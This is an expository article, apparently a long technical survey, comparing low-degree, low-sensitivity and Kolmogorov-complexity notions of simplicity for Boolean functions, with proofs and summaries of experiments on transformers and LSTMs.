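# Low-degree and low-sensitivity bias versus Kolmogorov simplicity in neural networks

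## What do degree, sensitivity and description length measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Usually, a great many functions fit the same examples but differ on other inputs, and trained networks tend to settle on simple ones. Machine-learning researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, but they mean different things by "simple". Some mean that a function combines only a few pieces of its input at a time, which is called low degree. Some mean that the output seldom changes when a single piece of the input changes, which is called low sensitivity. Others mean that a short computer program can produce the function, which is called low Kolmogorov complexity.

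Boolean functions are the usual test cases. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one bit (or, in looser usage, a real number). There are 2^n possible inputs, and each can receive either output, so there are 2^(2^n) functions with one-bit outputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions of seven bits, for which there are only 128 inputs but about 3 × 10^38 functions. If a learner is given the correct outputs for 64 of those inputs, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still fit them, one for each way of filling in the other 64 outputs.

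An unbiased learner, which picks at random among the functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on the unseen inputs. The neural networks did much better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. All the learners had 64 training examples, so the gap comes from the networks' inductive bias, meaning their preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so a preference for simple functions helps only when the targets are simple too.

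Mingard and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. Much of the other evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version. The model starts with a vector of numbers for each position in the string, which encodes the position and its bit. In the attention step, each layer computes a set of positive weights for every position, which add up to 1, and uses them to average linearly transformed vectors from the whole string. A small network then processes that average separately at each position, and the layer adds the result to the position's old vector. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard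 deviation. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position.

Averaging suits some functions well, such as MAJORITY, which returns the more common bit in a string. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) points out that a single layer can compute it. Equal attention weights give the fraction of ones, and the model only has to compare that fraction with one half.

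### Functions as sums of products

From here on, +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, as in O'Donnell's (2021) textbook on Boolean functions. With this convention, the product of all n bits is PARITY, the function that indicates whether the number of 1 bits is even or odd. The product is +1 when an even number of the bits are −1, and −1 when an odd number are.

Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products, in exactly one way:

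f(x) = Σ c(S) · x(S)

This sum, the Fourier-Walsh expansion of f, runs over all 2^n subsets S of the n positions. Here x(S) is the product of the bits in S (1 for the empty set), and c(S) is a numerical coefficient. Each c(S) is the average of f(x) times x(S) over all inputs, because x(S) times x(T) averages to 0 whenever S and T differ.

Take MAJORITY on three bits, and think of the bits as votes. Voter 1 sides with the majority on six of the eight inputs and against it on two, so the coefficient on x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. By symmetry x₂ and x₃ get 1/2 as well. For the product x₁x₂x₃, look first at the two unanimous inputs, where the majority and the product agree: both are +1 for three +1s, and both are −1 for three −1s. On the six split inputs they disagree. The input (+1, +1, −1), for instance, has majority +1 and product −1. That makes the coefficient (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The constant term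 and the three products of two bits all get 0, because reversing every vote reverses the majority but leaves a product of two bits as it was, so the inputs cancel in pairs. Altogether:

MAJORITY(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

Half the sum of the votes is ±3/2 on unanimous inputs and ±1/2 on split ones. The last term corrects both to ±1.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, reach the same formula by adding eight polynomials, one per input. Each polynomial equals the function at its own input and is zero at the other seven. This construction works for any function, so every function has an expansion. The expansion is unique because there are 2^n products and the functions on n bits form a space of 2^n dimensions.

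When the outputs are ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1 (Parseval's theorem), so each is a share of the total weight. Three-bit majority has 3/4 of its weight on single bits and 1/4 on the product of all three.

The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest product that appears, here 3. It's a crude measure because a tiny coefficient counts as much as a large one. MAJORITY on n bits has degree n, but for odd n the product of all n bits carries only about 2/(πn) of the weight, or about 0.6 percent at n = 101. The single bits together carry about 64 percent when n is large.

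*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the degree profile, which lists the weight on products of each size, from the largest down. For three-bit majority it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). When two functions have different profiles, the lower profile is the one with the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. The real-valued functions x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ both have degree 2, but the first puts a weight of 2 on pairs and the second only 1, so the second has the lower profile. The paper uses this order to define the min-degree interpolator, the function with the lowest profile among all those that fit the training data.

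### Flipping one bit at a time

The sensitivity of f at an input x is the number of bits in x that change the output when flipped individually. Average sensitivity is the mean over all 2^n inputs, and maximum sensitivity is the largest value at any input. Kövér and colleagues also keep the sensitivity profile, which counts the inputs at each sensitivity from 0 to n. Three-bit majority has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111, and sensitivity 2 at the other six inputs, where flipping either of the two matching bits changes the output. Its average sensitivity is therefore 12/8 = 1.5.

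FIRST, the function that copies the first bit, has sensitivity 1 everywhere. PARITY has sensitivity n everywhere, since every flip changes the answer. MAJORITY has sensitivity 0 on most inputs and is sensitive only on those closest to a tie. With 101 bits, about 16 percent of inputs split 51 to 50. Each of those has sensitivity 51, so the average over all inputs is about 8. Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain that, for general n, a fraction of inputs of order 1/√n has sensitivity of order n, so the average is of order √n. The maximum is n/2 rounded down, plus 1. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give n for the near-ties, which is too high because only flipping a bit on the majority side can change the answer.

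Average sensitivity has two common variants. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, divide it by n to compare strings of different lengths. The result is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. For functions with real-valued outputs, where a flip can change the output by varying amounts, Hahn and Rofin add up a quarter of the squared change from each flip. When the outputs are ±1, this sum equals the number of flips that change the output.

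Average sensitivity and the Fourier-Walsh expansion look like separate ways of describing a function, but an exact identity connects them:

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · c(S)²

Here |S| is the number of bits in the product. The following proof is in O'Donnell. Flipping bit i changes the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the others unchanged. So half the difference between the old and new outputs is the part of the expansion made up of products containing i. This half-difference is ±1 if the flip changes the output and 0 if it doesn't, so its average square is the fraction of inputs on which it does. By Parseval's theorem, the average square is also the total weight of the products containing i. Summed over all n bits, these fractions give the average sensitivity, and each product's weight is counted |S| times, once for each bit it contains.

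For three-bit majority the identity gives 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5, as the direct count did.

Average sensitivity is thus the average size of a function's products, weighted by their squared coefficients, whereas degree is the size of the largest product. For functions with ±1 outputs, average sensitivity therefore can't exceed degree. A junta, a function that depends on only a few of its input bits, is low on both measures, because a function that depends on k bits has degree and average sensitivity of at most k. A function that outputs +1 on exactly half its inputs has no constant term, so all its weight is on products of one or more bits. Its average sensitivity is therefore at least 1, and FIRST's is exactly 1.

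### The length of the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much text it takes to specify a function, regardless of how the output responds to the input bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who founded the field in the 1960s. A Boolean function of n bits is completely described by its truth table, the string of 2^n output bits for all inputs in a standard order. The function's complexity is defined as the complexity of this string.

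Most truth tables have no short program. There are 2^m truth tables of length m, but fewer than 2^(m − 10) programs shorter than m − 10 bits. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

Solomonoff defined the probability of a string as the chance that a universal computer prints it when the program is chosen by coin flips. This probability, called the universal prior, is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print the string, so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The shortest programs dominate the sum. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that the prior probability of a string equals 2^(−K) up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

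Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior depend on the choice of universal computer. A program written for one universal computer will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it. Switching computers therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter, and the universal prior by at most a constant factor. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting the complexities from reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

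Changing the computer used to define description length can shift it by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for long strings. But a Boolean function with seven input bits has a truth table of only 128 bits, so a shift of that size could overturn any ranking of such functions. With twenty input bits, the truth table has over a million entries, and the shift is too small to close the gap between a random function and one with a short rule. The order among functions with short rules can still depend on which computer is used.

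The other difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, stop at the first one with complexity above a billion bits, and print it. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but by definition no program that short can print that string. The universal prior is also uncomputable, even after one has chosen a computer, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, although computable approximations to it exist. One can always get an upper bound on K, since the length of any program that prints the string is one.

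Experimenters use substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files, to the function's truth table. Average sensitivity is much easier to estimate. For inputs longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues average over 10,000 sampled strings.

### Four functions compared

In the table below, a random function is one whose 2^n outputs come from fair coin flips. Flipping an input bit changes its output with probability one half, so its average sensitivity is about n/2. Its degree is n unless it agrees with PARITY on exactly half of all inputs, which has a chance of less than one in a thousand at n = 20. The three named functions each need a fixed program plus about log n bits to specify n. PARITY's program is therefore about as long as FIRST's, even though PARITY has the highest average sensitivity of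 the four functions.

| Function on n bits | Degree | Average sensitivity | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST (copy the first bit) | 1 | 1 | a constant plus about log n bits |
| MAJORITY | n | about √(2n/π), so of order √n | a constant plus about log n bits |
| PARITY | n | n | a constant plus about log n bits |
| Random function | n, almost always | about n/2 | about 2^n bits |

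## Which functions are simple by one measure and complex by the other?

Like PARITY, some functions that look like random noise are highly sensitive but can be produced by short programs. Other functions hardly ever change their output when an input bit is flipped, but no short program can produce them.

### Short programs that look random

A pseudorandom function is a fixed program that takes an input and a secret key of, say, 128 bits, and returns one bit. Someone without the key can ask for the output on any inputs they like, but they have no fast way to tell whether the outputs come from the program or from coin flips. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist but haven't proved it.

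A pseudorandom function must have average sensitivity close to n/2, as a random function does. Flipping random bits of random inputs gives a quick estimate of average sensitivity, so a noticeable difference would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which the definition rules out. Since average sensitivity can't exceed degree, the degree is at least about n/2 too.

With 40 input bits, the truth table has about a trillion entries, but the fixed program, the 128-bit key and a few bits for n specify all of them. Compression programs don't help find this short description, because a fast compressor that shortened the table would also distinguish the function from a random one. Under the Lempel-Ziv measure that Mingard and colleagues use, the function would look random.

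### Insensitive functions without a short program

Take 20 input bits, which give 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs. Let a function return +1 everywhere except on a randomly chosen 1 percent of the inputs, where it returns −1. To specify the function, one has to say which 10,486 inputs are the exceptions. The number of bits this takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices, which is very nearly

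2^20 × [0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99)] = 1,048,576 × 0.0808 ≈ 84,700

By the counting argument for truth tables, almost none of these functions has a description much shorter than that. But their average sensitivity is only about 0.4. Flipping one of the 20 input bits changes the output only if exactly one of the two inputs, before and after the flip, is an exception. This has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so the average sensitivity is 20 × 0.0198 ≈ 0.4.

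A random junta on 4 of the 20 bits can be described in about 28 bits: 2^4 = 16 for its table and log₂ 4,845 ≈ 12 to specify which of the 4,845 possible sets of four bits it depends on. Flipping one of those four bits changes the output half the time, so the average sensitivity is about 2. The junta is five times as sensitive as the function with random exceptions, but its description is about 3,000 times shorter.

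A function that is almost constant must have low average sensitivity, however its exceptions are arranged. Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, give the minimum for a function with a share μ of exceptions as 2μ log₂(1/μ), which is 0.13 for μ = 0.01. The maximum is 2μn = 0.4, when no two exceptions are neighbours. But the example doesn't depend on lopsided outputs. Reversing FIRST's output on a random 1 percent of inputs gives a function that is +1 on about half of all inputs and has an average sensitivity of about 1.36, against 1 for FIRST itself. The new function needs the same 84,700 extra bits.

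The gap between the two measures widens with the number of input bits, n. Flipping a random fraction 1/n of a constant function's outputs keeps its average sensitivity below 2 for every n, but listing the flipped outputs would take about 10^29 bits when n = 100.

| Function on 20 bits | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Degree | Bits needed besides a fixed program and n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
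| PARITY | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Pseudorandom, 128-bit key | about 10 | 19 or 20, almost always | 20, almost always | 128 |
| Constant except on a random 1% | about 0.4 | 20, almost always | 20, almost always | about 84,700 |
| Random junta on 4 bits | about 2 | at most 4 | at most 4 | about 28 |

The function with random exceptions scores low only on average sensitivity. Most of its exceptions have no other exception next to them, so flipping any one of the 20 input bits at such an exception changes the output.

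### What low degree guarantees

The measures agree on most functions, because a random function is almost always complex by all of them. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, shows that some other function with ±1 outputs almost always has exactly the same coefficients as a random function on all products of up to nearly n/2 bits. When products of up to slightly more than n/2 bits are included, the coefficients determine the function.

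Functions of low degree are very different. Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, proved that a function with ±1 outputs and degree d depends on only a limited number of bits, however long the input is. Suppose f depends on bit i. Half the difference between the outputs before and after flipping bit i is a sum of products that all contain xᵢ. Dividing by xᵢ leaves a polynomial in the other bits that has degree at most d − 1 and isn't zero everywhere. A polynomial of degree k that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a share 2^(−k) of the inputs. So flipping bit i changes the output on at least a share 2^(−(d−1)) of them. Added up over all bits, these shares give the average sensitivity, which is at most d. If f depends on r bits, then r × 2^(−(d−1)) ≤ d, or

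r ≤ d · 2^(d−1)

The 1994 paper gives the bound as d · 2^d because its proof uses degree d where d − 1 would be enough. Later papers quote the sharper bound.

For degree 2 the bound is 4 bits, and the following function reaches it:

(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ − x₂x₄)/2

The function equals x₁x₃ when x₃ and x₄ are equal, and x₂x₃ when they differ. So its output is always ±1, although no product contains more than two bits.

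For degree 9 and above, Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, lowered the bound on how many bits a function of degree d can depend on to 4.394 · 2^d. This can be improved by at most a constant factor, because *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (2018) constructs functions of every degree d that depend on 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2 bits.

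This also bounds the description length of f, because we can specify f by naming its r relevant bits, which takes at most r log₂ n bits, and writing out a table with 2^r entries. For degree 2 and n = 20, the total is at most 28 bits, the same as for the random junta. For degree 3, the bound is 4,096 bits for the table plus 17 for the choice of 12 relevant bits.

Listing the coefficients gives a much shorter description at degree 3. When inputs and outputs are written as 0 and 1, a function of degree d is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Changing back to ±1 makes the coefficients multiples of 2^(1−d). Since their squares add up to 1, at most 4^(d−1) of them can be nonzero, or 16 at degree 3. With 20 input bits there are 1,351 products of at most three bits, so naming one takes about 10.4 bits, and its coefficient takes another 3. The whole function fits into about 215 bits. For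 a fixed degree, n affects only the number of bits needed to name each product, so the description grows no faster than log n.

All this requires the outputs to be ±1. The average of all n bits, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, has degree 1 and depends on every bit. If each bit has its own arbitrary weight, an exact description has to list all n weights. An approximate description can still be short when the outputs stay between −1 and 1. *Learning Low-Degree Functions from a Logarithmic Number of Random Queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) proves that for a fixed degree and accuracy, a number of random examples proportional to log n is enough to approximate such a function. The method estimates the coefficients from the examples and keeps only the large ones, whose number has a limit that doesn't depend on n.

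### From degree to maximum sensitivity

A low maximum sensitivity also forces the degree to be fairly low. Whether it does so was an open question for almost thirty years, under the name of the Sensitivity Conjecture, and the best bounds known were exponential. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled it with a proof of about two pages:

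maximum sensitivity ≥ √degree

The first step is older and comes from Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial. Take a largest product in f, with d bits, and fix all the other bits in any way. This leaves a function on d bits that still contains the product of all d and is no more sensitive than f. Multiply this function by PARITY. The result's average is the coefficient on the full product, which isn't zero, so it takes one of its two values on more than half of the 2^d inputs. Call this set H. If two inputs in H differ in one bit, PARITY differs between them but the multiplied function doesn't, so f must differ. The number of neighbours an input in H has within H is therefore at most its sensitivity.

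Huang's contribution was to show that some input in H has at least √d neighbours in H. He wrote down a table of 2^d rows and columns, one for each input, with an entry of +1 or −1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. With his choice of signs, multiplying the table by itself gives d times the identity. It follows that the table multiplies every vector in a space of dimension 2^(d−1) by √d. Vectors that are zero outside H form a space of more than 2^(d−1) dimensions, so the two spaces share a nonzero vector. Look at its largest entry, ignoring signs. √d times this entry equals a signed sum of the entries at neighbouring inputs in H, none of which is larger. There must be at least √d of them. (Huang's paper uses a theorem about eigenvalues for this last part, but counting dimensions is enough.)

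The bound can't be improved. The AND of four ORs, taken over four separate groups of four bits, has degree 16 and maximum sensitivity 4. No such bound holds for average sensitivity. For example, the AND of 20 bits has degree 20 and an average sensitivity of 0.00004.

### Does low sensitivity imply a short description?

Bhattamishra and colleagues write that "functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity", and add in a footnote that the converse can fail. PARITY, for example, has low Kolmogorov complexity but high sensitivity. Whether the quoted statement is true depends on how sensitivity is defined.

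A function with low enough maximum sensitivity has a short description. Wellens gives a short proof that a function with maximum sensitivity s depends on at most s · 4^(s−1) input bits. Hans-Ulrich Simon proved a slightly weaker form in the early 1980s, before Huang's theorem. For s = 2 the bound is 8 input bits, so a function of 20 input bits can be described in about 273 bits. For s = 3 the bound is 48, which is no restriction when n = 20.

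*Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound that still works there. If a function has maximum sensitivity s, its outputs on inputs with at most 2s ones determine all the others. An input with 2s + 1 ones has 2s + 1 neighbours with one fewer 1, whose outputs are already known. At most s of these neighbours can disagree with it, so its output matches the majority of theirs. The same argument then applies to inputs with 2s + 2 ones, and so on. For n = 20 and s = 3, the outputs on the 60,460 inputs with at most six ones determine the other 988,116. Those outputs are 6 percent of the truth table, so the description is much shorter than the full table but still long. Low maximum sensitivity cannot guarantee a very much shorter description in general, because every junta on s bits has maximum sensitivity at most s, and most of these juntas need about 2^s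 bits for their tables.

The statement is false for average sensitivity. The function with random exceptions has an average sensitivity of 0.4 but needs about 84,700 bits to describe. This matters for interpreting Bhattamishra and colleagues' results, because their experiments measure average sensitivity, but the bound in their appendix, taken from Gopalan and colleagues, is on the number of functions with low maximum sensitivity.

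*Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates* (Friedgut, 1998) gives the closest true version of the statement. If f has average sensitivity K, then for every ε > 0 there is a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its input bits, that uses at most 2^(O(K/ε)) bits and agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor in the exponent.

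The theorem only guarantees an approximation to f, which can omit nearly all of f's description. For the function with random exceptions and ε = 0.01, the constant +1 is a valid junta that depends on no input bits. It is correct on 99 percent of inputs but contains none of the 84,700 bits that describe the exceptions. If only the error rate on random inputs matters, those bits may be unimportant. Kolmogorov complexity still counts them because it is defined on the exact truth table.

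The approximating junta can still be very large. If the hidden constant were 1, an average sensitivity of 2 and an error of 10 percent would allow a junta on 2^20 bits, which could include every input bit of a function with fewer than a million. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) points out that the size of the junta's table can be doubly exponential in K/ε. A better proof can't shrink the junta in general, because Friedgut also found functions that need juntas of this size, as *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) reports. The same paper proves a far smaller bound, proportional to K² for a fixed error, for functions that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff. MAJORITY belongs to this class, but its K² is of order n.

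The theorem also assumes that zeros and ones are equally likely. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 only with a small probability p, and redefine K as the sum, over all bits, of the probability that redrawing the bit changes the output. For the OR of 1/p bits, K stays below 1, but no junta of fixed size approximates the function closely as p shrinks. In *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, Filmus and Minzer (2026) replace the junta with a list of rules, where the first rule that applies gives the output. Each rule checks whether certain bits, at most 2^(O(K/ε)) of them, are all 1. The number of rules has no such limit, so this result doesn't bound description length either.

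### PARITY against a junta under the universal prior

The universal prior gives a function a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is now its Kolmogorov complexity. The odds between two functions are therefore 2 to the power of the difference in their description lengths. PARITY and a junta on four bits both need a fixed program and the value of n. A typical junta also needs 16 bits for its table and the logarithm of the number of ways to choose four bits out of n. So the odds in favour of PARITY are about

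A × 2^16 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

where A is a constant that depends on how long the two fixed programs are. If A is 1, the odds are about 3 × 10^8 to 1 for n = 20, 3 × 10^11 to 1 for n = 100, and 3 × 10^15 to 1 for n = 1,000. They grow like n^4. A preference for low degree would rank the two the other way round at every n above 4. Against FIRST, by contrast, PARITY's odds stay within a constant factor however large n becomes.

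These are the odds against one particular junta. If they are N to 1, there are about N juntas on four bits, so all of them together have roughly the same weight as PARITY, again up to a constant factor.

But setting A to 1 is arbitrary, because its value depends on the choice of universal computer. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, and the gap at n = 20 is only 28 bits. Suppose that on some computer PARITY's fixed program is 100 bits longer than the junta's. Then A is 2^(−100), the odds at n = 20 are about 4 × 10^21 to 1 against PARITY, and PARITY doesn't come out ahead until n reaches about 4.6 million. The formula correctly describes what happens as n grows without limit, but for short inputs its result depends mostly on the choice of computer.

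A shift of a few hundred bits in description length matters less for larger juntas. A random junta on 10 of 20 bits needs 1,024 bits for its table and about 17 to specify which bits it uses, so PARITY would still have a much shorter description after such a shift.

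## How sensitive are the functions that networks compute, untrained and trained?

No program can compute the universal prior, but one can sample a neural network's prior over functions. Choosing the weights at random and running the network on every input produces one Boolean function. Repeating this many times shows roughly how often random networks compute each function.

### From random weights to trained networks

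Suppose training worked by guess and check: draw random weights, keep them if the network fits all the training data, and otherwise draw again. By Bayes' rule, the chance of ending up with a function f that fits the data would be

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

Here P(f) is the share of random networks that compute f, and P(data) is the share that fit the data. P(data) is the same for every f, so guess and check doesn't change the relative odds of two functions that both fit the data. If random networks compute FIRST a thousand times as often as another function that fits the data, guess and check also returns FIRST a thousand times as often.

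Real training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), by Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, compared gradient descent with guess and check on a Boolean target. Two variants of gradient descent found individual functions about as often as an approximate version of guess and check did, although there were also possible signs that the two methods sometimes diverge. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared them across a range of architectures and datasets. The frequencies matched to first order, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings.

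Good generalization doesn't seem to require gradient descent. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that random networks that happen to fit the training data also do well on new data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) report that this does not hold for a network they designed to have no preference for simple functions.

Gradient descent can still learn rare functions, because it can find a precise combination of weights that random draws would almost never hit. With enough data, only one function fits, so the prior affects how long guess and check takes but not which function it returns.

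Kövér and colleagues cite newer results by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) and by Dziugaite and Roy (2025). These results relate the share of weight settings that compute the target to how well a random network that fits the data generalizes. Kövér and colleagues prove that this share approaches zero for FIRST as inputs grow longer, yet their transformers learned FIRST perfectly on 100 bits. The limit may therefore matter little at practical input lengths.

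### Random transformers and recurrent networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. They drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, and from the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialization, which practitioners use to start training and which gives much smaller weights. For each architecture setting, they drew between 75 and 1,000 networks, mostly with 20-bit inputs, and measured average sensitivity divided by the input length n. A random function has a value of about 1/2 on this measure, and PARITY has a value of 1.

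The transformers' scores clustered near zero with both kinds of large weights, while the LSTMs scored much higher, though still below random functions. Both architectures scored low with Xavier weights, and the transformers scored lower than the LSTMs. With uniformly distributed weights, adding layers raised the scores, but even 12-layer transformers were heavily biased towards low sensitivity compared with one-layer LSTMs. The transformers' scores fell as strings got longer, while the LSTMs' scores stayed quite high for strings of up to 200 bits.

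A network can have low sensitivity because it gives the same answer on almost every input. Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured three other properties on 7-bit strings: how evenly the outputs split, the size of the smallest AND/OR formula for the function, and the share of inputs where flipping a single bit can change the output. All three were correlated with sensitivity, so random networks alone can't show which of these properties the architecture favours.

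They also searched for PARITY on five-bit strings. A uniform choice among all functions would pick it less than once in two billion draws, but about 1 in 30,000 of 10 million small LSTMs with random weights computed it. An LSTM needs only one bit of memory for PARITY, flipped at each 1, so the prior gives unusually high probability to a function that has maximum sensitivity but a short program suited to the architecture. None of 10 million random transformers computed PARITY, but 10 million uniform draws would almost certainly have missed it too, so the result shows only that random transformers compute PARITY less often than random LSTMs do.

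Kövér and colleagues repeated the random-weight experiment in 2026 with 100-bit strings and 500 transformers for each of four weight schemes. Their uniform and normal weights were ten times smaller than those in the earlier study, and the vast majority of strings still had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. Insensitive functions aren't common enough to explain this. In a random function, each of the 2^n inputs has sensitivity 0 with probability 2^(−n), so on average one input does, and about 37 percent of random functions have no such input.

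### Training on random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues then followed sensitivity through training. They generated 20 datasets, each with 1,000 random 40-bit strings labeled by coin flips, and trained networks on them until the networks made no errors. The chance that a dataset contains two strings that differ in exactly one bit is about 1 in 55,000. The training data therefore almost never indicate whether flipping one bit changes the label, so the sensitivity of the final function has to come from the network's inductive bias.

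Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, although both fitted all the labels. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 random labels for strings of the same length. In some settings the transformers never fitted the data, and their sensitivity stayed near zero.

### PARITY of all bits, or of four

Transformers and LSTMs differed most on two tasks with 40-bit strings, each with 30,000 training examples. The first was PARITY of all 40 bits. LSTMs learned it easily and generalized well, while transformers struggled even to fit the training examples. The second was the parity of 4 hidden bits among the 40, whose sensitivity is 0.1 on a scale where PARITY's is 1. Transformers generalized well on this task, while LSTMs reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data but stayed near 50 percent, the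 level of guessing, on new strings. The two functions have nearly the same description length, since the second needs only about 16 extra bits to specify its four positions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also combined both tasks in one dataset of 30-bit strings, where the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four of them. LSTMs fitted every training example but generalized only on strings labeled by the parity of all the bits. Transformers reached only about 75 percent training accuracy, because they learned the four-bit parity but performed at chance on the other half of the data.

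The contrast depends on input length, since both architectures learn both tasks on inputs of up to 20 bits. Transformers could learn the parity of 4 bits among 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, but they overfitted in every run with 1,000. They also failed to generalize well when 5 of 100 bits mattered.

Transformers learned the four-bit parity perfectly even with 5 to 20 percent of the training labels flipped, although some runs memorized the flipped labels after much longer training. Noisy labels also did little harm when transformers learned majorities of five hidden bits, functions that copy a single bit, and random juntas on 5 of 50 bits. LSTMs memorized the wrong labels, and on the longer inputs their accuracy on new strings fell below 75 percent.

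Low average sensitivity alone can't explain this robustness. Memorizing 3,000 wrong labels among 2^40 inputs changes a function's average sensitivity by less than a millionth, so by this measure the memorizing function is about as simple as the correct one. The LSTMs that overfitted became much more sensitive than the target, so they had done more than add isolated exceptions to it. Bhattamishra and colleagues write that the low-sensitivity bias may be related to the transformers' success on sparse functions but doesn't directly explain it.

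Two of their results go against the hypothesis that transformers generalize better because they favour insensitive functions. When they inserted meaningless symbols so that the strings varied in length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well, and both failed on long strings. They also trained both architectures to classify reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets as positive or negative, and estimated sensitivity by replacing one word at a time with a random one. Sensitivity rose during training, as it had for bit strings, but transformers didn't end up less sensitive than LSTMs. The difference between the architectures may therefore be specific to bit strings of fixed length.

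### Errors in the input bits

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with errors in the inputs instead of the labels. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p before giving it to the network. When the label was the majority of a few hidden bits and there were 2,000 training examples, the median transformer of 300 beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise.

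These majorities, which all had an odd number of bits, are unusually easy to learn from noisy inputs. The best prediction for a noisy string is the sign of the target's average over the clean strings it may have come from. Averaging multiplies the coefficient of each product of k bits by (1 − 2p)^k. At p = 0.1, the coefficient of a single bit falls to 80 percent of its original value, and that of a product of four bits falls to 41 percent. A parity has only one coefficient, which shrinks but keeps its sign, so the best prediction is still the parity. For a majority of an odd number of bits, the best prediction is also still the majority.

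For most other functions, the best prediction on noisy strings is a function less sensitive than the target. In 3,200 trials with random juntas on 5 to 8 bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings. They did worse on clean strings the more the target's sensitivity exceeded that of the best prediction on noisy strings.

This alone doesn't demonstrate a bias, because any learner that minimizes its error on noisy data should learn the function that best predicts that data. So Peters and colleagues built a target for which a far less sensitive function is about equally accurate on noisy strings. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, while LSTMs memorized the training data. When the training objective also penalized low sensitivity, transformers learned the true target, though only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. Because the two functions are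 about equally accurate on the noisy data, this experiment shows the transformers' bias more directly than the juntas do.

### Distances in fully connected networks

Proofs are easier for fully connected networks. When such a network is very wide and has random weights, its outputs before rounding to ±1 have a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between two outputs depends only on how many bits their inputs share. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) used this to calculate how far a typical input is from the nearest input with the opposite answer. The networks had ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0.

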